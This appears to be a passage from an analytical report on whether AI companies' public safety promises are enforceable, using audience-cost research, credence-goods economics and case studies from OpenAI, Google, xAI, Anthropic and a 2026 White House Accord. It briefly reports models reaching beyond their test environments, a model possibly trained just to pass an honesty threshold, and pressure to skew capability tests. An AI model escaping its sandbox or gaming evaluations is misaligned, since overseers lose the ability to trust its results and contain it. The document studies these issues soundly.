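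The most convincing evidence for the theory would be a case where the public punished a leader for breaking a threat even though it liked the outcome. When leaders did suffer for backing down, the public had usually been demanding a hard line anyway. A leader in that position may fear being caught bluffing or may fear defying the voters, and the record rarely shows which. The dovish survey respondents did prefer an unwanted war to an empty threat, but a penalty of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale could easily go unnoticed in a real crisis.

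Snyder and Borghard add that people care about their country's honour largely regardless of whether the leader made an explicit threat. If the public judges AI companies the same way, it will be angry about a reckless release whether or not the company had promised to be careful. Fear of that anger might still make companies more cautious, but the promise would add little to their caution.

Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs influenced them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) tested Fearon's claim, derived from his crisis game, that democracies can make more believable threats. Two studies from 2001 had supported the claim using existing databases of international disputes. Downes and Sechser judged those databases unsuitable for the question and compiled their own, limited to military threats and their outcomes.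 In the new data, democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states.

This last result is weaker evidence against audience costs than it may seem. Jessica Weeks has argued that leaders in some authoritarian systems face similar costs. If so, comparing democracies with autocracies would show little difference even if audience costs worked well in both. The result does undermine the idea that promises need elections to be believable, which may encourage anyone hoping to hold an unelected company to its word.

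### Costs that leaders avoid

Kenneth Schultz (2001) explained why the historical record might show few cases of punishment even if publics were willing to punish leaders who back down. Leaders who expect a large penalty for backing down will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. The threats they do make and then abandon will mostly be those for which they expected a small penalty. Historians can observe the penalty only in these cases, so they will underestimate the penalty that other leaders would have faced.

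Suppose that ten leaders would each lose 5 points of approval for backing down from a threat, and ten others would each lose 30. Each leader thinks that making a threat would bring a benefit worth 3 points, with a 30% chance of having to back down. The expected loss from a threat is 1.5 points for the first group and 9 for the second, so only the first group makes threats. About three of them back down and lose 5 points each. A historian who studied these crises would conclude that a leader who backs down loses 5 points, although the average across all twenty leaders would be 17.5.

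Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that audience costs are a causal mechanism, not an outcome that researchers can simply count.

Schultz's argument explains the missing punishments, but it doesn't show that public anger makes leaders keep their promises. In the example, the ten leaders with the most to fear made no threats, so their publics influenced them only by making them say less. Snyder and Borghard's observation that leaders avoid clear threats fits this account as well as their own. The distinction matters for AI safety because fear of the reaction to a broken promise could lead a company either to test its models, which would make it safer, or to refuse to promise tests, which would not. In both cases, the public would have no broken promise to punish.

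### How to tell an absent cost from an unseen one

Survey experiments avoid this selection problem because the researcher, not the leader, decides whether the promise is broken. They are good evidence that people are willing to disapprove, but the theory needs more than disapproval. The subtitle of *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, a later working paper (Tomz 2009), lists attitudes, expectations and institutions. A survey of the public measures attitudes, but it can't show whether leaders expect disapproval to hurt them, or whether anything in the political system makes that happen.

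Breaches that the promiser did not foresee can help measure the penalty for breaking a promise, since the promiser could not have known to avoid them by making no promise. If a company discovers that a software fault disabled the tests it had promised, and customers leave when it discloses this, the penalty is real. If they hear about it and stay, that is evidence against a penalty. People forgive accidents more readily than deliberate breaches, so these cases will tend to understate the penalty for breaking a promise on purpose.

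Private records can help show whether a leader kept a promise out of fear of punishment. Such a leader leaves no punishment for historians to find, but may well have discussed that fear with advisers. If the minutes of many crises record worries about allies, money and troops but never about looking inconsistent at home, it is harder to argue that audience costs influenced the leaders' decisions. Schlesinger and Levy, in a 2021 study of Britain during the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–64, suggest that leaders may not be aware of audience costs, and that politicians may have learned to anticipate them. The equivalent evidence for an AI company would be internal messages in which managers decide whether to delay a release.

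The ways leaders protect themselves from criticism also show that they fear it. In 2006 Todd Allee and Paul Huth found that governments sometimes refer a dispute to an international court so that they can blame the court for a concession they might otherwise have negotiated themselves. They would have little reason to do this if they expected no criticism. Vague promises are harder to interpret, because a leader might want flexibility for reasons unrelated to public anger.

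The most informative evidence would come from a change in the expected penalty that was unrelated to the promiser's own plans. Suppose several companies have made the same promise about testing, and one of them signs a large customer that can cancel if the company breaks it. If that company then tests more thoroughly and the others don't, the expected penalty is probably affecting its conduct. If nothing changes, either its managers don't take the penalty seriously or the penalty is too small to outweigh the gain from testing less thoroughly. Researchers would also have to check that the customer didn't choose the company because it was already becoming more careful.

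### From presidents to AI companies

All the experiments described above concern national leaders and war, so applying their results to companies is a guess about how people think. People might punish a company less than a leader if they care more about national honour than about a software supplier's word, or more if they are less forgiving of a company that misled them than of a leader who bluffed an adversary.

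Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could describe a company that had promised independent tests before every release, and vary whether it ran them and whether it gave a reason for skipping them. They should also include a company that had said nothing about testing. Levy and colleagues point out that the usual baseline in these surveys is a president who announces that the country will stay out of the conflict, not one who stays silent. Without a silent company for comparison, managers couldn't learn from the survey whether breaking a promise would leave them worse off than never making one.

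Disapproving of a president also requires no sacrifice from a respondent, unlike giving up a useful product, so a 12-point fall in approval might translate into a much smaller fall in sales. The experiments show that some people would be willing to act, which is part of the condition for a self-enforcing promise, but they provide little evidence about how many would or what the company would lose.

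Every respondent also reads about both the promise and the breach. If only one person in five hears about a real breach, a penalty of 12 points among those people shrinks to 2.4 points across the public. If those people also hear a reason for the breach that they accept, and it works as well as it did for the president who had promised to stay out, the penalty shrinks to less than half a point.

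## How the wording of a promise decides whether it can be broken

The public can punish a broken promise only if it can tell that the promise was broken, and whoever makes the promise usually writes it. A company that expects trouble keeping a promise can protect itself by writing "aim to" instead of "will", leaving out a date, or keeping the right to decide what a key term means.

The wording of a promise can decide whether it meets the condition for being self-enforcing, (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *s* × *C* > *B*. Suppose again that a company gains 100 by breaking the promise, that punishment would cost it 1,000, and that an audience convinced of a breach acts half the time. If the company has promised "appropriate testing", people who distrust it will accuse it whatever it does, and people who like it will assume it did enough. The audience might judge the promise broken 30% of the time when the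 company skips its tests and 25% of the time when it runs them. Skipping the tests then adds only 25 to the company's expected losses, which is less than the 100 it gains, so it skips them. If the company has instead promised to publish the results of three named tests before release, the figures might be 60% and 5%. Skipping the tests then adds 275, so the company runs them.

### Four tests of a clause

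Four questions help to predict whether anyone could show that a company had broken a clause:

1. Is there a stated act? "We will publish the results" contains one, and "we take safety seriously" does not.
2. Is there a date? Without one, a company that has done nothing can reply that it is still working on it.
3. If the promise is conditional, is the trigger measurable? A promise to stop "if risks become unacceptable" depends on the company's own opinion, while a score on a public test does not.
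4. Is there a rule for changing the promise? Without one, a company that drops it can call this an update and critics can call it a breach, and neither is clearly wrong.

A clause doesn't have to pass all four. An unconditional promise to publish a document needs a date but no trigger, and a promise about every future release needs no separate date.

| Clause | Stated act | Date | Measurable trigger | Rule for changing it |
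|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Yes, with some room for interpretation | Open-ended | Not needed | No procedure |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for one line of safety research | Yes, but hard to measure | Within four years | Not needed | None |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Yes | Before the next capability level | Partly, with Anthropic as judge | Yes, with board approval |
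| Seoul signatories, 2024: publish a safety framework | Yes | Before the summit in France | Not needed | None for the deadline |
| xAI, 2025: release no model that lies more than half the time on a named test | Yes | At each release | Yes | xAI's own decision |
| White House Accord signatories, 2026: hire an external auditor | Yes | 31 December 2026 | Not needed | None |

### Promises with a number or a deadline

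In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. (Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.) In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

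It is hard to say what OpenAI had to do to keep this promise, even though it includes a number. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023. The promise then came to 200 units, or 50 a year for four years. If the company's supply later grew to 10,000 units a year, those 50 units would be half of one per cent of it, whereas someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 2,000 a year. OpenAI could also count safety research by other teams towards the total, and the four years do not end until mid-2027. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was far from doing what most readers had understood it to promise, but it could still argue that it had not broken its word.

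The Seoul deadline was easier to check. The signatories had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published policies, including Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the commitments after Seoul. Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of these companies may say that none of their models are dangerous enough to need such a policy, but the promise to publish contained no exception for that.

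A company can also meet a deadline by publishing very little. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which reports the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. A fuller version followed in August. Gallagher counts xAI as six months late, but xAI had published something by the day of the summit, and the promise did not name anyone to decide whether a draft was good enough.

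The August version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of whether models say things that contradict what they appear to believe. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for writing code. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

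This is the nearest thing in the record to a breach that anyone can verify by comparing two numbers. It also shows that a measurable trigger gives a company a reason to improve the number, whether or not the underlying risk falls. xAI's next reported score, for Grok 4.1 Thinking, was 49%, just below the threshold. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed.

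### Promises that depend on a definition

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A short card appeared about three weeks later. In the White House commitments, Google had promised reports on all significant public releases within scope, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was putting its safety measures into practice. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it published cards when models became generally available.

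In late August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The lawmakers' case was reasonable under the ordinary meaning of the words, since anyone could use the model in March. But neither set of commitments contained a deadline for the report or a definition of a release, which made a breach harder to prove. The letter asked Google to define deployment and set a timetable for publishing its safety evaluations.

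A similar dispute arose in February 2026. Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher notes that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

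A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used it for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. The inference is plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, the quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, and Google says that it did. The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to see as anything other than a material increase in performance, but showing that the increase was material is not enough to show that Google broke the commitment.

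The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in the same month, was about which safeguards the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

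OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so under its own interpretation, the safeguards depended on a condition it could not reliably measure. Outsiders could never show that the condition had been met, and even the company would have trouble knowing. A company or government that wants to be held to a conditional promise should include a default, such as applying the safeguards until a test shows they are unnecessary.

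In all three disputes, the company interpreted its own wording after it had released the model. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before release.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company doesn't need to argue about the meaning of a promise if it can change the text. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. In a post explaining them, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security,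 among other goals. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law.

Google may have abandoned the old rule for the reasons it gave, and it is coherent to think that democracies need such weapons. But Google breaks no promise by signing a military contract after February 2025, because the promise no longer exists. Critics can object only to the new policy or to Google's decision to change it.

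OpenAI reserved the right to change its promise. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

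Critics worry that this clause lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. If each developer may relax its rules a little whenever a competitor does, standards can fall step by step without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which limits the fall in its own standards but doesn't prevent it. Still, the clause is easier to test than the general right to revise that every company already has. OpenAI would breach it by making an adjustment in secret, or one that left its safeguards weaker than the rival's. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's system is "high-risk" and its safeguards "comparable".

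Anthropic's change was the most contested because its promise had been the strongest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the protective measures required at each, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. The October 2024 update, announced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, made the assessments more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

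Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral pledge to pause. It contains a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports with provision for external review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Gallagher).

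Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence by one of the people who helped to design the original policy, denies that this was a breach. It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its ability to change course later.

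Some of Anthropic's own staff seem to have encouraged that impression. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, a critic recalls talking with Anthropic employees about earlier, vaguer assurances that the company would not push AI capabilities forward. The critic writes that almost all of these employees contrasted those assurances with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how the public forms its idea of a promise from interviews, conversations and headlines, while the company can later defend itself with the escape clause in the text. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

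People who say Anthropic broke its promise with the change of February 2026 are mistaken, unless it had already trained or released something that the old version ruled out, because openly rewriting a promise is not in itself a breach. They may still have been right to feel misled, since a promise can be honest in every sentence and leave most people believing something false if its headline is prominent and its exception is easy to miss.

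### Is a promise that can be rewritten still a promise?

Critics of such revisions say that a commitment has value only when it is inconvenient to keep, and that this is exactly when companies revise it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, predicted in July 2024 that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In Gallagher's summary, they reason that training a leading model costs billions, and that the investors and compute suppliers who make this possible will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. They conclude that even a company whose founders care mainly about safety must behave much like one that cares mainly about profit, or lose the means to compete.

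Small revisions can also escape notice. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, found that an earlier version of the policy had already replaced detailed evaluations, meant to give warning of a fourth safety level, with general thresholds for that level. The article raises the question of what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that the company could not change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, had to propose changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body.

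This procedure makes a hasty change less likely and leaves a record of who approved it. But it gives customers and the public no say, and directors may face the same commercial pressure as the managers who propose the change.

Defenders of revision point out that nobody in 2023 knew which tests would reveal dangerous abilities or which safeguards would work. A company that discovers a better test should not have to keep running a worse one because it once promised to. This is a strong argument for changing tests and thresholds but a weaker one for removing the pause, because a company can learn more about measurement and still promise to stop if the results are bad. Kaplan instead cited the behaviour of competitors.

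If one careful company stops and three careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company will have lost its influence over customers, researchers and legislators. Whether this is true depends on facts that outsiders can only estimate, such as how far ahead the company is and whether a public halt would embarrass its rivals into following. But companies already knew in 2023 that they had competitors. A company that was willing to pause only alongside others could have said so in the first sentence of its promise and named the rivals. It would have won less praise but had less to withdraw later.

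Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, speaking from inside Anthropic, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means a ruinous delay, the people who run the tests know which result their colleagues are hoping for. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But a company may fool itself about the evidence when a rule is too hard to obey, and outsiders would find that much harder to detect than a revised policy. On this view, it is better for a company that cannot keep a promise to say so openly than to leave the wording unchanged and skew its tests.

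This seems right but incomplete. Unlike a quiet breach, an open revision gives the public a date, two texts to compare and somebody to question. But a company that openly abandons a restraint is still no longer bound by it. Open revision is an improvement only if the company would otherwise have broken the promise quietly, and in that case the critics were right to doubt the promise.

Revision can also make a policy stricter. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of external reviewers and to request external reviews of risk reports. A rule against all changes would have prevented these additions, so it makes more sense to let a company tighten a promise immediately but loosen it only slowly.

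A small extension of the earlier condition shows why. Let *R* be what a company loses by openly changing its promise, through criticism and lost trust. If false accusations are left aside, the company now has three choices: to keep the promise, to break it, or to rewrite it and then do what the old version forbade. It keeps the promise only if

*d*₁ × *s* × *C* > *B* and *R* > *B*.

Suppose a company expects a punishment of 500 for breaking its promise, a gain of 100 from releasing early, and a loss of 60 from revising the promise (*R*). It will revise the promise and come out 40 ahead, because breaking it would leave the company 400 behind. Stricter wording and better monitoring would raise the expected punishment but wouldn't change this choice. *R* may well be low, since companies usually give reasons for a revision, and in the survey experiments a good reason removed most of the penalty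 for inconsistency.

A rule for changing the promise can help by slowing revision. If the company has to give six months' notice before a weaker version takes effect, a competitor's launch may by then have reduced the value of an early release to 20, less than the 60 the company would lose by revising. The notice period has to cover changes to the rule itself, or the company could abolish the rule the day before weakening the promise. Delay would be dangerous if a company had to react quickly to a new threat, which is another reason to limit the rule to changes that loosen the promise. Laws that oblige companies to follow their published frameworks change what a company would lose by breaching its framework, but they may not change what it would lose by rewriting it.

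Punishing companies harshly for revising or breaking their promises can discourage them from making clear ones. Anthropic drew criticism for revising its promise to pause. A developer that had never made such a promise would not have faced the same criticism.

### The White House Accord and its first deadlines

The most recent large promise by American developers shows what vagueness looks like at first and how much a few dates can change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the document that Trump called "morally binding". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. It describes four layers of controls and audits:

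1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
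4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees them.

The strength of the promise is slightly unclear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, stresses that companies "should" implement the four layers, a word that normally introduces advice. Near the end, however, the signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not any law requires it. This statement makes it fair to treat the layers as commitments, but a company that wanted to minimise them would quote the "should" wording.

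The accord provides no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. According to a commentary in Mondaq, it also sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no requirement to publish the results. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant for a narrow review, keep the report private and announce that it had passed. The board committee has no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

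If a signatory's model broke into another company's systems next month, the signatory could still claim to have kept its promise about unintended hacking. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), that promise followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies promised to implement controls, so the signatory could say that it had controls and that they had failed. To dispute this, critics would need to know what the controls were, and the accord doesn't oblige anyone to tell them.

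Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the 2023 White House commitments, which also relied on companies monitoring themselves. The one advance Sanger sees is that the companies have agreed to embed outside experts with the power to raise the alarm, though some signatories had made such pledges separately. But the text that Republic World quotes only requires a company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and a week's visit from an auditor would satisfy that.

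On 3 December 2026 Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and the White House announced the first deadlines. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It made some parts of the accord easier to test, but not all. The milestones and due dates below come from CNA's report of the White House statement.

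| Milestone | Due | Could outsiders see that a company had missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Hardly, because a company can give the task to an existing team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Probably, if they ask for the auditor's name |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the announcement has to be public |
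| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
| Have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Hardly, and the companies "will aim to" do it |

The companies "committed" to having minimum standards in place but "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee first meets in March can say it aimed for January. The promise about standards has a firm verb and a date, but it doesn't specify what the standards must contain. A single page of general principles might count, and nobody outside the company would know.

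Hiring an auditor is the most useful of the five for an outsider, because a second organisation can confirm or deny it. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House set no date for finishing an audit and did not define the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract for work that begins in the summer.

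When these reports appeared on 4 December, none of the deadlines had passed. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor and a copy of its announcement about internal controls. A company that has no announcement will have missed the deadline it promised to meet, unless it can claim that it announced the process only to the task force. A company that refuses to name its auditor may have kept its promise, since it never agreed to make the name public, but it will have to explain why the public should believe that it did.

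## Why technical risks are hard for the public to judge

Even when a company makes a clear promise with a deadline, the public still has to find out whether the company kept it. This is easy if the promise was to publish a document, but many of the promises that matter most for severe risks concern work inside the company, such as testing a model or protecting its weights.

If a company promises to test every new model for the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that fails, the public faces four obstacles in judging fairly whether the company kept this promise.

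AI companies run safety tests out of public view, so people who use a released model can't tell whether the company ran all the tests, ran half of them, or ran them and ignored the results. Economists call this hidden action. An outsider with access to the company's records could find out what the company did.

Most people would still struggle to interpret the records. A report might include a model's score of 62% on a set of virology questions. Whether this is alarming depends on how hard the questions were, how well a trained biologist does on them, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Readers who know neither biology nor AI have to trust an expert to interpret the score.

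Harm from a skipped test is also rare, or slow to arrive. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and most of those who try will fail with or without a model's help. So a company that breaks its promise will usually look just like one that keeps it, perhaps for years. (Governments have a similar problem, because voters seldom notice the disasters that a policy prevented.)

Accidents happen to careful companies too. A model can pass every promised test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for. If people treat each accident as proof of a broken promise, they will punish some companies that kept theirs.

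The last two obstacles make hidden action such a serious problem. Slantchev explains that people can work out what somebody did without seeing it if actions lead reliably to outcomes. If every skipped test led promptly to a disaster, and no completed test ever did, the public could tell without inspecting a company whether it had skipped a test.

### Repairs, operations and safety tests

Economists have studied the same difficulty in garages and hospitals. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term added to an older classification of goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate the older categories in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge once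 they drink it.

Car repairs are a standard example of a credence good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which a patient may blame the dentist when a wisdom tooth starts to hurt, although the tooth was in perfect condition at the last check-up and the dentist did nothing wrong.

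Expert sellers seem to take advantage of customers who can't check their advice. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss figures don't prove fraud, since doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery, but they are consistent with experts treating customers differently when the customers can check.

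An AI company's safety promise is harder to judge than a car repair in one respect, because customers probably won't notice if the company does too little testing, as it is tempted to do. A car owner can't tell whether a mechanic did more work than necessary, but she will soon notice if he did too little, because the car won't start.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have reason to be honest when three conditions hold: customers are alike, it is wasteful to have one expert diagnose a problem and another fix it, and either the customer can verify which treatment she received or the expert is liable if the treatment was inadequate. Asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car is a simple form of verification, and a warranty is a simple form of liability.

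The closest equivalent to the replaced part is a detailed test record that a competent person could examine. Something like a warranty would help less, since it pays only after harm has occurred and somebody has traced it to the seller. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers have trouble judging those services even after receiving them.

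### How much people can learn from accidents

The public learns little about whether a company kept its safety promises by waiting for something to go wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company has broken its promise to test. Within a year, a serious incident follows in 10% of cases where a company broke the promise and 5% of cases where it kept it. Testing halves the risk, so it is well worth doing. But a year without an incident would lower the outsiders' estimate only from 20% to about 19%, and a serious incident would raise it only to about 33%.

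The table applies these rates to 1,000 such promises. It also shows the results of an audit that flags 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of kept promises.

| What outsiders see | Promises broken (of 200) | Promises kept (of 800) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| A quiet year | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| The audit flags the company | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| The audit clears the company | 40 | 720 | 5% |

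An incident raises the chance of a breach from 20% to one third. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1/3.

Breaking the promise doubles a company's risk of an incident, but most incidents still happen at companies that keep it, because there are many more of them. A year without an incident only slightly lowers the estimated probability that a company is breaking its promise, from 20% to about 19%. Ten such years in a row would lower it to about 13%, assuming the company either kept or broke its promise the whole time.

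The same numbers fit into the condition for a self-enforcing promise, (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *s* × *C* > *B*. If the audience treats every incident as a breach and has no other evidence, *d*₁ is 0.10 and *d*₀ is 0.05. With a punishment of 1,000 and a 50% chance that the audience acts, breaking the promise adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 to the company's expected losses. The company gains 100 by breaking it, so it skips the tests. It would skip them even if the audience were certain to act after every incident, because breaking the promise would then add 50 to its expected losses.

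A harsher punishment could work in principle, but it would have to exceed 4,000. At that level, a company that kept its promise would expect to lose 100 a year through bad luck, so it might prefer not to make the promise.

An audience that wants to be fair may not punish incidents anyway, since on these figures the company probably kept its word. There is still an argument for punishing them. In *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) argue that the penalties citizens impose on a leader should come from their preferences about outcomes, but needn't directly reflect how they feel about the leader's actions. Customers might similarly punish every serious incident to encourage care in future, without claiming to know which companies were careless. But the encouragement is worth only 25 here, because incidents are rare even among careless companies,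 and careful companies still have half as many as careless ones.

The problem is much worse for the most severe risks. Suppose incidents were a hundred times rarer, following 0.1% of breaches and 0.05% of kept promises. An incident would still raise the probability that the company had broken its promise to one third, because a breach would still double the risk. But breaking the promise would add only 0.25 to the company's expected losses. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, which shrinks as incidents become rarer, while the inference people should draw from an incident depends on their ratio. To deter a breach, the punishment would now have to exceed 400,000, and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

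Acting on the audit in the table works far better than waiting for incidents. If the audience does so, breaking the promise adds (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 1,000 = 350 to the company's expected losses, and the company runs its tests. The auditor doesn't have to be very accurate. One that caught 30% of breaches and wrongly accused 5% of companies that kept their promises would add 125, which is still enough. But an auditor that flagged 80% of breaches and 65% of kept promises would add only 75, too little to make the company run its tests.

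An audit is much more effective because the auditor looks at what the company did and doesn't have to wait for harm. It can also help people interpret an accident. If a company that the audit has flagged has an accident, the chance of a breach rises to 80%, provided that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to which companies have accidents. The figures assume that the auditor can see the relevant records, understands them and reports honestly.

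### Why silence isn't a confession

The public might not need an auditor if it assumed the worst of any company that doesn't publish its test results. Dranove and Jin trace this idea to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, who both argued that sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily.

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company scores 50, the average. The companies with 70 and 90 can improve on that by publishing. Customers then know that the remaining three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That leaves two companies with an average of 20, and the one with 30 publishes. The last company gains nothing by publishing its score of 10, but customers can work it out anyway.

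Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, customers could treat a company's silence as a very bad result, and companies that had run their tests would hurry to prove it. Dranove and Jin list the conditions unravelling requires, several of which are hard to meet. Disclosure must be free and verifiable, sellers must know the quality of their own products, quality must lie on a single well-defined scale, and customers must draw the right conclusion when a seller says nothing.

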